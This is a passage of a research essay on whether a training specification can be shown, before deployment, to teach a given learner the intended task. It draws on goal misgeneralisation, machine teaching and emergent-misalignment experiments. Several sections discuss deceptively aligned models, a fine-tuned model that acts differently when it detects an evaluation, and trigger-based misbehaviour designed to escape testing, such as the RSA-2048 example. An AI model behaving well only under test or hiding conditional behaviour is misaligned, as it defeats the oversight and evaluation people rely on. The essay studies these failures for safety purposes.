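# Can we check before deployment that a specification will teach a particular learner the intended task?

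## What it means for a specification to be adequate for a particular learner

A task specification is everything a person supplies to define the task a machine learning system should perform. It may consist of labelled examples, judgements about which of two outputs is better, written instructions, a reward signal, or a mixture of these. A learner, meaning a training procedure together with the model it starts from, turns the specification into a trained model. The same procedure applied to an untrained network and to a network already trained on much of the web therefore counts as two learners.

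Specifications are almost always incomplete. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, describe a user who says they enjoy articles about tennis. The user may follow the professional circuit or may want to improve their serve, and a few sample articles may not settle whether tennis-themed satire counts. The trained model will still produce some output for the satire, and that output depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it arrive at one solution over another when both fit the training data.

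The gap does little harm while inputs resemble the training data. It matters off-distribution, where inputs differ from the training data, because two solutions that agreed throughout training can behave differently there. An unintended solution fits the specification on the training data but departs from what the person wanted on other inputs. We need to define when a specification is "enough" before we can ask whether anyone can rule out such solutions ahead of deployment, and the easiest way to do that is with a toy example.

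### Red squares and blue circles

Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, describe an object classifier whose training data contain only red squares and blue circles. Suppose the red squares carry the label "yes" and the blue circles the label "no". Nothing in the data fixes the answer for a blue square or for a red circle. With two open cases and two possible answers to each, four rules fit the data perfectly:

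| Rule | Blue square | Red circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour: yes if red | no | yes |
| Shape: yes if square | yes | no |
| Either: yes if red or square | yes | yes |
| Both: yes only if red and square | no | no |

A colour-first learner learns the colour rule whenever the data permit it, and a shape-first learner does the same with the shape rule. Both produce models that score 100 per cent on the training data and would do so on any fresh sample of red squares and blue circles. The two models therefore have the same ordinary test accuracy, even though they disagree on every blue square.

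Suppose the person intends shape. The original data already suffice for the shape-first learner. The colour-first learner needs an example that the colour rule gets wrong, such as a blue square marked yes or a red circle marked no, so no number of extra red squares would help. Tamkin and colleagues suggest asking about blue squares. Whether that is enough depends on which rule the learner tries after colour. If it tries shape next, either example will do. If it tries the "either" rule next, it needs the red circle, because that rule also accepts blue squares and a model trained with only the blue square added would go on to accept red circles. If it tries the "both" rule next, it needs the blue square, because that rule already rejects red circles. A learner that ranks shape last needs both examples.

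If the person intends colour, the colour-first learner needs no correction, but the shape-first learner does. Whether these data are sufficient therefore depends on which learner is being taught.

Real systems have shown both a preference for colour and a preference for shape. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem, which matched the original line in colour but not in shape, 89 per cent of the time. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes they had designed, and found that shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Both groups trained image-processing networks by reinforcement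 learning (training by reward) on the pixels of a maze, so a description that general would not have been enough to predict which preference an agent would have.

The list of candidate rules may be wrong. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the yellow-line maze in simpler form and traced much of the agents' apparent preference for colour to the way computers encode images. The network receives a picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Because yellow is red plus green, an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Many of their agents chose a green line over a yellow gem. Someone listing candidate rules would probably have included "colour" and "shape" but left out "bright in the green channel".

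### The definition

Most of the notation comes from Li and colleagues. They treat what the person wants as a function f from inputs to outputs. The learning algorithm takes a specification s and returns a model f̂(s), and they measure how much f̂(s) disagrees with f on average over some population of inputs. They want to compare ways of questioning people, so they pay little attention to the learner. The present question requires explicit attention to both the learner and the role of chance in training.

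Write L for the learner and S for the specification. Write D for the deployment distribution: the inputs the model will meet in use, with their frequencies. Training involves randomness, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the examples; call that r, and call the resulting model L(S, r). Let err_D(h) be the share of inputs drawn from D on which a model h departs from what the person wanted. The person picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Then S is adequate for L when

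Pr_r [ err_D( L(S, r) ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

A specification is adequate for a particular learner if, with probability at least 1 − δ, training the learner on it produces a model whose error rate in deployment is at most ε. If the task has a reward, the shortfall in intended reward can replace the error rate. If a few errors would be disastrous, errors need to be weighted by harm, because an error rate counts them all equally.

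The same data can be adequate or inadequate depending on D and ε. Suppose the person wants the classifier to sort by shape, and that 3 per cent of the inputs in use are blue squares and none are red circles. A colour-first learner then produces a model with 3 per cent error, so the original data are adequate for that learner at a tolerance of 5 per cent but not at 1 per cent. The definition includes a failure probability because the same learner can produce different models in different training runs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, and some came to prefer the green line while others preferred the yellow gem.

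A specification can be adequate for a particular learner without being logically complete. The shape-first learner, for example, learns the intended rule from data that are also consistent with three other rules. A learner can also fail when the specification does contain the answer. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. During training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so a careful reader of its history could have worked out the goal, but the agent did not. Agents trained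 on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

### When the learner is known, checking is bookkeeping

Machine teaching is the theory of how to choose examples that lead a known learner to a chosen concept. In the classical model, examples teach a concept only if no other concept in the class fits them. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries et al., 2017) lets the teacher use the learner's bias. Teacher and learner share an order of preference over the concepts, and the learner adopts the concept it ranks highest among those that fit the examples. The examples therefore need to rule out only the other concepts that the learner does not rank below the target.

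This makes the adequacy check mechanical for a finite class. We can list the concepts, remove every one that gets an example wrong, and check whether the target outranks all the other remaining concepts. If it does, the specification is adequate with ε and δ both zero. If it doesn't, the highest-ranked remaining concept is the unintended solution the learner will reach, and any input on which it differs from the target is an example worth adding. We followed this procedure by hand for the coloured shapes.

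When we know which concepts a learner prefers, a few examples can be enough to teach a concept that no finite set could otherwise identify. Gao and colleagues consider all intervals from 0 to some point a below 1. Without a preference, no finite set of examples picks out one interval, since a slightly longer one always fits too. For a learner that prefers shorter intervals, the single example "a belongs" is enough. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, give each concept a numerical weight and describe an infinite class in which, without the weights, no finite set of examples identifies any concept. With the weights, the top concept, at 0.30, needs no examples because the learner would choose it anyway. A concept weighted 0.05 needs two examples, one to rule out its rivals at 0.25 and 0.20 and another to rule out the rival at 0.30. Other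 concepts still fit both examples, but the learner gives them less weight and so chooses the intended one.

Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, study a learner that chooses partly by chance, which is closer to the definition above. The learner keeps a score for each hypothesis and multiplies it by 1 − η whenever the hypothesis gets an example wrong. The learning rate η lies between 0 and 1, and at 1 a single mistake eliminates a hypothesis. The learner then picks its final hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to score. Its expected error is the average of the hypotheses' errors weighted by their scores, so anyone with the scores can compute it and compare it with ε.

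In the coloured-shapes example, suppose the colour rule has a starting score of 0.6, the shape rule 0.2, and the two mixed rules 0.1 each. The person intends shape, and deployment is an even mix of all four kinds of object. The colour rule errs on half of the objects and each mixed rule on a quarter, so the expected error is 0.35. If one blue square marked yes is added, with η = 1, only the "shape" and "either" rules survive, at odds of two to one, and the expected error drops to about 0.08. However, one run in three still ends in the "either" rule, which has an error of 0.25, so at a tolerance of 0.1 the data are adequate only for someone who accepts a failure probability of a third. With η = 0.5, the colour rule keeps half its score, and the same added example leaves an expected error of about 0.29.

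What the checker knows about the learner therefore matters, and Devidze and colleagues prove, for a very simple learner, that some properties must be known more accurately than others. If every estimate of the learner's starting scores is within 20 per cent of the truth, the learner's error stays within one and a half times the target. Errors about the learning rate have no such bound, because for a misjudgement of any given size there are problems on which the learner ends with an error of at least one half. These are worst-case results and may not reflect typical cases.

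### CoinRun

For deep neural networks, nobody has the list of concepts or the order of preference, and researchers have mostly discovered the bias from its effects. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with program-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to start at the left of each level and get past obstacles and enemies, with 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. For testing, they put it at a random reachable spot. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before, and this behaviour was consistent across ten random seeds.

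The reward was exactly the one the designers wanted, but the reward and the training levels together were inadequate, because "reach the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same points on every training level. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, a term they adopted from Shah and colleagues. It occurs when an agent competently pursues, off-distribution, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Such an agent can get much further towards the wrong goal than one that loses its skills in a new setting.

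To break the link between the coin and its usual place, the researchers raised the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin from 0 to 20 per cent. Two per cent was enough to improve the agents' behaviour greatly, and more helped further. But 2 per cent is not a reliable rule of thumb. In a companion experiment, the agent learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. Spreading the cheese over a region around that corner also broke the link between goal and place, yet the agents kept steering by location until the region was quite large.

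Written instructions do not necessarily close such gaps either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked dialogues about evaluating arithmetic expressions, each with exactly two unknown variables, and an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. Given an expression with no unknowns, the model output redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before the answer.

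In CoinRun the fix was easy because the designers knew which correlation to break. Sometimes a learner can help to find it. Tamkin and colleagues let image classifiers choose the unlabelled pictures they were least confident about for a person to label next. In one of their datasets, 95 per cent of the land birds and water birds appear against the matching background. A model with prior training on a large image collection picked out the mismatched pictures and needed a fifth of the labels that random selection required. Models without prior training did no better than with random selection, or did worse. The method also requires some mismatched birds in the pool of unlabelled pictures.

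### One dataset, many learners

The CoinRun experiments changed the specification and kept the learner. Research on emergent misalignment now makes it possible to keep the specification and change the learner. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is fine-tuned, or trained further on a smaller dataset, using data with a narrow flaw. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security holes. The resulting model's answers to unrelated questions expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, while those of a copy fine-tuned on secure code did not. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the size of the effect depended on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked out afterwards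 as interesting, against 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds for all but one. The models then completed 240 sentence openings such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as showing the effect if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure version.

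The effect reappeared in GPT-4o but was weaker. On the original eight questions, 7.5 per cent of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 0.2 per cent after training on secure code. Among the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect on both seeds. The gap was 3.06 and 4.42 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 points for Qwen3-235B. Three models, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed the effect on only one seed, and the other seven did not show it.

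Suppose somebody wants a model that writes insecure code, perhaps as exercises for security students, and otherwise behaves as it did before. On this evidence, the dataset is inadequate for DeepSeek-V3.1. For Llama-3.1-70B, the answer depends on δ, and two runs are far too few to estimate it. No problem appeared for a small model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that does not show there is none.

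The training procedure mattered as well as the starting model. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3 per cent of the default, 76.5 per cent of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7 per cent of its performance on the coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40, with no significant misalignment. The misalignment appeared later, as training continued on more examples of the same kind. This cannot happen with Gao and colleagues' idealised learners, because a set of examples that teaches them the concept will still teach it after more correct examples are added.

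The contrast between models calls for caution. Model size correlated with the severity of misalignment (0.67), but across only 13 models, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects or differences between model families might explain the correlation. The contrast also depends on the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same set of sentence openings. This is less surprising than it looks, because medical recklessness is much closer to what those openings measure, but a developer could not have inferred it from a model's resistance to insecure code.

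### Before training and after it

A specification can be checked at two points, the first of which is before training, when there are data and a learner but no model. A check at this point assesses adequacy exactly as defined, as a probability over all the training runs that might follow. The evidence has to come from the data, theory, or experience with similar learners.

Brown and Young's study gives an example of such evidence. They tried to predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes from its training history alone. Their method simulates how a few hidden quantities, roughly the value the agent attaches to each colour and shape, grow during training. They report strong predictive accuracy, including on kinds of training history not used to fit the method. They also found that values from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, which is a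 good reason to count the starting model as part of the learner. However, the setting was deliberately simple, and the predictions about new agents relied on off-distribution observations of similar ones, since the method was fitted to the choices of 298 trained agents facing unfamiliar pairs of objects.

After training, the outcome is fixed, and the question before deployment is whether the resulting model h satisfies err_D(h) ≤ ε. People can run h on inputs of their choosing and inspect its internals. The result of these checks applies only to that model. If one training run in five goes wrong, four models in five should pass, but someone who tests one good model and then retrains on the same data with a new seed has no grounds for trusting the replacement. A failed model is more informative about the specification, because if the data were adequate at δ = 0.01, a model with error above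 ε would occur in at most 1% of runs.

Whether it is more useful to check before or after training depends on the decision. A company about to release one finished model needs to know whether that model learned the intended task. A company that will fine-tune a new starting model on the same data every few months needs to know whether the data are adequate for the learner. If it checks before training, it can still fix a gap by adding a few labels.

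At both moments the main risk is a false pass, in which a check clears an inadequate specification or model, and this can easily happen. A tester who had kept the coin at the right-hand end of every CoinRun level would have passed all the agents with excellent scores. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they were trying to provoke this kind of failure in the agents and had a fair idea of where to look.

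## The argument that adequacy cannot be checked in advance

The objection to advance checks generalises from cases like CoinRun, in which a tester who did not suspect the coin's position would have had no reason to move it. On this view, anyone who wants to find out whether a specification is adequate must already know which wrong solution the learner is inclined towards, and someone who knew that would hardly need the check. The argument has five premises:

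1. The training data fit many solutions, and these give different outputs on some of the inputs the model will meet in deployment.
2. The learner's inductive bias settles which of the solutions training produces.
3. A test can tell the intended solution from an unintended one only if it includes an input on which the two differ.
4. To choose such an input, the tester must know what the unintended solution is.
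5. Which unintended solution the learner will reach is the very thing the tester hoped to find out.

If all five premises hold, testing can confirm a suspected failure but can never rule out failures that nobody has suspected. Most of the dispute concerns premises 4 and 5.

Premise 1 holds for nearly any task worth giving to a learning system, since it fails only when the examples cover every input that matters or the learner is too limited to represent more than one fitting solution. The objection may not even need it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, consider data that do single out the intended solution as the best fit, and explain why a learner might settle on another one anyway. They draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how a Bayesian learner (one that spreads its belief over all possible parameter settings and updates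 on evidence) chooses between solutions. Each solution has a loss ℓ, which measures how badly it fits, and a complexity λ. Suppose u is simple and unintended, while v is more complex, intended and fits better. After n examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the learner still prefers u as long as

n / log n < (λ_v − λ_u) / (ℓ_u − ℓ_v).

With a complexity gap of 5 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 500, and the unintended solution remains more probable until there are about 4,200 examples. This result is about Bayesian inference, but developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment in which transformers trained by gradient descent also approached a simpler solution first and a more complex one later. If that is typical, a learner can learn an unintended solution even when the data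 in principle rule out every alternative to the intended one.

### Two functions that pass the same test

Premise 3 is a matter of logic. Let f be the intended function, T the set of inputs in the test, and A any set of inputs outside T. Let g equal f everywhere except on A, where g is always wrong. The two functions give identical outputs throughout the test, so any rule that bases its verdict on those outputs must pass g if it passes f. Yet g's error in deployment, err_D(g), is the share of deployment inputs that fall in A, which can be as large as the share of deployment inputs outside T.

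Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help the tester. The first input is the same for both functions and gets the same answer, so the second input is the same too, and so on. In the coloured-shapes example, f could be the shape rule and g the "either" rule. Both pass a test that contains only red squares, blue circles and blue squares. If red circles make up 10 per cent of deployment inputs, g is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

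The proof is sound but too weak to support the objection, because g depends on T. For every test that leaves something out, some bad function would pass it. The proof doesn't show that a single bad function would pass every test, or that the learner in question would ever produce a bad function that passes.

### When the correct answers are missing

A tester can know far more than a finite list of outputs and still be unable to work out how accurate a classifier will be in deployment. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider a tester who knows the full training distribution, including labels, and how often each input will occur in deployment, but not how likely each label is for each deployment input. They prove that the tester can work out the deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if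 the available knowledge and assumptions leave only one possibility for those probabilities.

Anyone who knows the labels can compute a classifier's accuracy. The converse also holds, because a tester who cannot determine the labels cannot determine the accuracy of every classifier. Suppose two labellings fit everything the tester knows. A classifier that answers 0 wherever the first labelling makes the label 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever the first makes it less likely, has a higher error under the first labelling than under the second. The tester cannot tell which labelling is real, and so cannot determine this classifier's accuracy. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift.

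In an invented example, half the patients at one clinic are ill, and 80 per cent of the ill and 20 per cent of the healthy have a cough. A crude model classifies every patient as ill. At a second clinic 68 per cent of patients cough, and nobody has diagnosed them yet. The tester's data fit two explanations, which imply different error rates for the model. The illness may be more common at the second clinic, with the ill and the healthy coughing at the same rates as before, which statisticians call label shift. Then 80 per cent of the patients are ill, and the model is wrong about 20 per cent. Or the second clinic may advertise to people with coughs, while patients with and without coughs are each as likely to be ill as at the first clinic, which is covariate shift. Then only 60.8 per cent are ill, and the model is wrong about 39.2 per cent.

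Garg and colleagues make the point with two overlapping bell curves. Their further claim that the two explanations imply different error rates for every classifier is too strong. A model that calls patients ill only if they cough is wrong about 20 per cent of all patients at the second clinic under either explanation. A cut-off halfway between two bell curves of equal weight in the training data also has the same error rate under both explanations. The theorem still holds, because it requires only one classifier with two possible error rates.

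A tester who knows which kind of shift has occurred can correct for it by reweighting the labelled data so that cases more common in deployment count for more. For covariate shift, this works only if every deployment input is of a kind that already occurs in the labelled data. Blue squares do not occur among the red squares and blue circles, so reweighting those data gives no information about them. Methods that predict accuracy from a model's confidence also rest on assumptions about the shift. Garg and colleagues propose one that did well on standard benchmarks, but they point out that it must fail on some shifts.

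However, Garg and colleagues' theorem only partly supports the objection, because it concerns testers who have no labels for deployment inputs. They acknowledge that testers could collect some, but set this option aside as too expensive and slow. The theorem therefore rules out a check that works everywhere without such labels, but leaves open a check in which a person judges the model's answers.

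### When the model can recognise a test

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) applies the two-function idea to language models whose behaviour may depend on whether they are in a test. His theorem assumes that the evaluator observes a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with testing, such as the wording of a prompt, and that two of the possible models behave identically throughout the test but differently elsewhere. In the proof, he writes the probability of each test conversation as a product of factors that are the same for both models. The conversations therefore have the same distribution, and no rule for judging them can tell the models apart better than chance.

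The conclusion that the test cannot separate the two models nearly restates the assumption that two such models exist. The theorem adds the signal z to the simple construction. A tester could type in every prompt that any user will ever type and still miss a difference, if something else about the setting reveals that it is a test. "Input" in the premises therefore has to cover everything the model receives, including its opening instructions and the format of the conversation.

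Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result", and that it might not hold for models too limited to represent the condition. The theorem also applies only to outputs. Two models that act alike in a test may differ in their internal computations, and he recommends examining those computations, though he does not claim that current tools are good enough.

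He also derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test or in real use, taking the two as equally likely beforehand. I measures how much the observations reveal about which setting the model is in. The probability of any given set of actions can then differ between the two settings by at most √(2I), with I in natural-logarithm units. If a test resembled deployment perfectly, I would be 0 and behaviour could not differ. When I is 0.01, the limit is about 14 percentage points, and when I is above 0.5, the limit exceeds 100 points and so rules nothing out. Even a 14-point limit would allow a disastrous action to be absent from tests but occur in one conversation in a thousand in real use.

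To show that such models exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on about 1,500 examples to output a refusal label when the opening instructions announced an evaluation and a compliance label when they announced deployment. On new prompts, the model chose the right label every time. He takes this as an answer to people who hope that a learner's preference for simple solutions would rule out such conditional behaviour.

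The experiment does not support that conclusion very well, because its training examples explicitly required the conditional behaviour, whereas the objection is about what learners do when the specification does not address it. The behaviour was also fragile. When Santos-Grueiro paraphrased the announcements, the model gave the intended label in 458 of 1,440 evaluation cases and 1 of 1,440 deployment cases, and it produced no valid label about two thirds of the time.

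### What it costs not to know the learner

*Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) works out how many examples a teacher needs when the teacher doesn't know which rules the learner might adopt. One of its constructions has six inputs of three numbers each: (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3), (2, 3, 1) and their negatives. The intended rule is to answer yes when the numbers are positive. The learner looks at only one position and picks a cut-off there.

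A teacher who knows which position the learner reads needs only two examples, the inputs closest to zero on either side in that position, while a teacher who doesn't know needs all six. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3), a learner that reads the second position sees "yes" only for the values 2 and 3, so it may put its cut-off at 1.5 and get the missing input wrong. With k numbers per input, the informed teacher still needs two examples, but the uninformed one needs all 2k. In another construction, the right answer is always no, and each rival rule is the function g with A reduced to a single point, so it answers yes to exactly one input. The teacher must again label every input.

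This is the objection in the form of a theorem, but it applies to a teacher who never looks at what the learner does. Dasgupta and colleagues go on to let the teacher hand over a few examples, run the resulting classifier on all the inputs, note the mistakes, and draw the next examples from among them. Inputs that successive classifiers keep getting wrong become more likely to be chosen. The teacher still needs no idea of which rules the learner favours. If there are m inputs and N possible rules, and an informed teacher would need t examples, then the expected number of examples is at most

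(1 + t log₂(2m)) × ln(N/δ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 inputs, 1,001 possible cut-offs, t = 2 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 227 examples instead of 1,000.

So premise 4 is false as stated. The teacher can find inputs that expose the unintended rule by running the classifier, without having guessed the rule. But the teacher must know the right answer for every input and run the classifiers on all of them. Dasgupta and colleagues show that this is unavoidable when the learner's rules are unknown. When there are too many inputs to list, they propose drawing a random sample and treating it as the complete list, which means accepting a small error rate.

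### Finding a difference without knowing where it lies

Random sampling works because, after training, there is only one function to examine, the trained model h, and it was fixed before the tester drew the test. The bad function in the two-function proof, by contrast, was built around a known test. If h errs on more than a share ε of deployment inputs, the probability that n independent draws all miss its errors is below (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 1 per cent, 299 draws bring that probability below 5 per cent. The tester needs correct answers for those 299 inputs but doesn't need a theory of what the model has learned.

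This reply defeats the argument as a general claim, because some specifications and learners can be checked before release without assuming anything about the learner's bias. But the conditions are demanding. The tester must be able to draw inputs from the same distribution as deployment, matching any cues that might reveal a test, and someone must be able to recognise a wrong answer. As with any check after training, a pass applies only to the model that was tested.

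Someone who cannot sample from deployment may still be able to find inputs on which solutions disagree. If two models trained on the same data label an input differently, the data did not determine its label, and we can see this without describing either model's rule. Dasgupta and colleagues describe a more thorough procedure, which adds the input to the training data first with the label yes and then with the label no, and checks whether the learner can fit all the data each time. If it can, the original data did not determine the label. In the coloured shapes example, with a learner that can represent all four rules, this procedure would identify the blue squares and the red circles.

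Large neural networks can fit almost any label on an unfamiliar input. The procedure would therefore flag nearly every input without showing which ones the learner will get wrong. Comparing trained models is more selective, but it misses any error the models share. Two colour-first models agree about every blue square, and both are wrong if the person meant shape. Detecting differences without naming them weakens the argument because the tester no longer has to guess the unintended solution in advance, but this method fails when a learner's bias is strong and consistent.

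### Where knowledge of the bias could come from

Premise 5 assumes that only the check itself could reveal the learner's bias. But how the same learner or a similar one resolved earlier ambiguities may already provide evidence of that bias.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher writing as evhub, compares a model that shares its developers' aims with a "deceptively aligned" model, which has a different aim and behaves well during training only so that it can pursue that aim later. The two behave identically throughout training by definition, so he argues that "we have to look at the inductive biases" to predict which one training will produce. He grants that developers can fix a case like CoinRun by moving the coin and, more generally, by training in varied enough environments. He worries about models that fully understand what the developers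 want and have a different aim anyway.

He said that nobody understood these biases well, so he considered two possibilities. The first was that similar training runs might produce very different models, depending on the path each run took. As evidence, he cited copies of the language model BERT that researchers had fine-tuned on the same data. Some performed alike on new tasks, while others differed widely. The second was that training might nearly always converge on the simplest solution that fits the data. In 2022 he leaned slightly towards convergence. This matters to anyone relying on a track record, because a handful of past runs is a good guide to the next one only if runs tend to converge.

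evhub illustrated bias with a coloured-shapes example much like the one above and asserted that networks always go by colour, although the maze experiments by Langosco's and Brown's groups pointed in different directions. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment on evhub's post that such preferences owe more to the data. Image networks go by texture, he argued, because developers train them on small random crops of each picture, in which a class keeps a recognisable texture but no recognisable shape. With larger crops, networks learn to go by shape. The reply was that data and bias are both essential, and that fixing only one of them leaves the outcome wide open. If Turner is right about the crops, a track record belongs to a whole training set-up, and a change as small as the size of the crops can make it worthless.

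Turner has also defended the view that people raise children successfully because they understand children's biases well. A parent who sees a boy scowl while agreeing to clean his room can predict, without any theory of the brain, that he will stop cleaning it once the rewards stop. If developers knew their learners that well, they could foresee unintended solutions before running any test. But parental insight probably doesn't explain much of the success. Children share their parents' genes and grow up in similar surroundings, and most end up with broadly similar values even when nobody tries to instill them. A neural network shares neither genes nor upbringing with its developers, who may have worked with the starting model for only a few months.

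A track record therefore answers premise 5 in principle, because it can supply the knowledge from outside the check. But in practice it only weakens the argument, because the tester has to assume that the new case resembles the old ones. That assumption failed in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, where resistance to insecure code did not carry over to reckless medical advice.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that tests cannot give adequate assurance for widely deployed general systems, because two networks can perform equally well on the training data while computing their answers in different ways. They think alignment requires a theory of how patterns in the data shape a model's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs. They consider the objection that trial and error has served machine learning well and may continue to do so. They also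 consider the objection that the theory may be out of reach, in which case the effort would be better spent on policy and on safeguards around deployed systems. They reply that engineers developed the steam engine largely by tinkering, until higher pressures and temperatures led to fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary.

The analogy is a reason to want the theory, but it doesn't show when the theory might arrive or how accurate it would have to be. The required accuracy may need to be high, since Devidze and colleagues found that misjudging the learning rate could ruin the teaching even for a very simple learner. The inequality from singular learning theory compares two solutions whose loss and complexity somebody has already estimated, so it can help predict whether a suspected shortcut will win, but it can't identify a shortcut nobody has thought of. To escape the argument altogether,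 a theory would have to generate the candidate solutions as well as rank them.

### How much the check has to guarantee

The argument is much weaker when the system has a narrow job. Santos-Grueiro simulated agents that cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. In his test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. He wrote one agent that always avoids lava and another that avoids it only where guardrails are dense and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In a simulated deployment with guardrails only half the time, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.381 per cent. He specified both agents by hand, so the simulation is not evidence about what training tends to produce.

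Yet an operator who used the shortcut-taking agent only on bridges with guardrails could expect about one failure in 12,500 crossings, as in the tests. The agent's unintended solution would not matter to this operator. The reply defeats the argument for deployments that stay within the tested conditions, because adequacy depends only on the inputs the system will receive. The operator does need a way to keep the system within those conditions, such as a filter that refuses any bridge without guardrails.

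General-purpose systems are harder to confine. evhub expects that developers will eventually put models in situations where a single action, or a few in a row, could cause a catastrophe before anyone could correct the model. The tolerance ε then has to be tiny. If one input in a million triggers such an action, a tester needs about three million random inputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that does, and somebody has to judge the outputs.

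Some triggers may be impossible to test for. When a commenter asked why developers could not simply run the model on other distributions, evhub answered that a model might misbehave only on inputs that are harder to produce than to recognise. He cited an example by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, involving RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody is known to have found. A model could behave well until its input contained the two primes. It could check them with one multiplication, but a tester cannot produce them, and inputs sampled from today's users would not contain them either. The tester could therefore know both the unintended solution and its trigger and still be unable to test for it. The example shows only that such a model could exist, and whether training would produce one depends, again, on the learner's bias.

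## Trial training runs: which solution the learner picks, and whether repeated runs agree

The most direct way to find out a learner's bias is to train it and look at the result. Developers can give the learner a small, deliberately ambiguous task and see which solution it reaches, or they can repeat the run they care about and see whether the resulting models agree. Repeated runs answer the objection better because they can expose a gap that nobody suspected, while an ambiguous task only compares solutions that somebody has thought of. However, repeated runs take more compute and miss any mistake common to all of them.

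### Underspecified demonstrations

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave ambiguous tasks to two versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model. They used in-context learning, which puts labelled examples in the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. Each prompt held 16 examples in which two features always agreed. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could have meant either sentiment or subject. The test used 1,200 texts in which the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

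Let f(x) be the label the prompted model gives to a text x, and h(x) the label that a feature h would give it. The model's accuracy on h is the share of test texts for which f(x) = h(x). There are only two labels, and the two features disagree on every test text, so the model's accuracies on them add up to 1. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 on sentiment has an accuracy of 0.1 on subject and is strongly biased towards sentiment.

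An accuracy near 0.5 is harder to interpret. The model may have no clear preference between the two features, or it may ignore both and use a third, such as the number of commas. The measure compares only the first two, so it can't distinguish these cases.

The original GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions were both much more likely to classify texts by sentiment than by alternatives such as length or the final punctuation mark. But on tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original model tended to rely on surface features such as shared words, whereas the further-trained version relied on meaning.

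Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards the less natural feature. On average across their tasks, the instruction-tuned model followed that feature on 30.5 per cent of test texts when the prompt was ambiguous. A written instruction raised the figure to 54.7 per cent, and a short explanation after each example raised it to 64.3 per cent. Adding examples that contradicted the default feature raised it only to 51.6 per cent. The prompts with these added examples showed which feature was intended, but the model still followed it only about half the time, so they were inadequate for this learner at any reasonable tolerance for error.

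### The inductive bias probe

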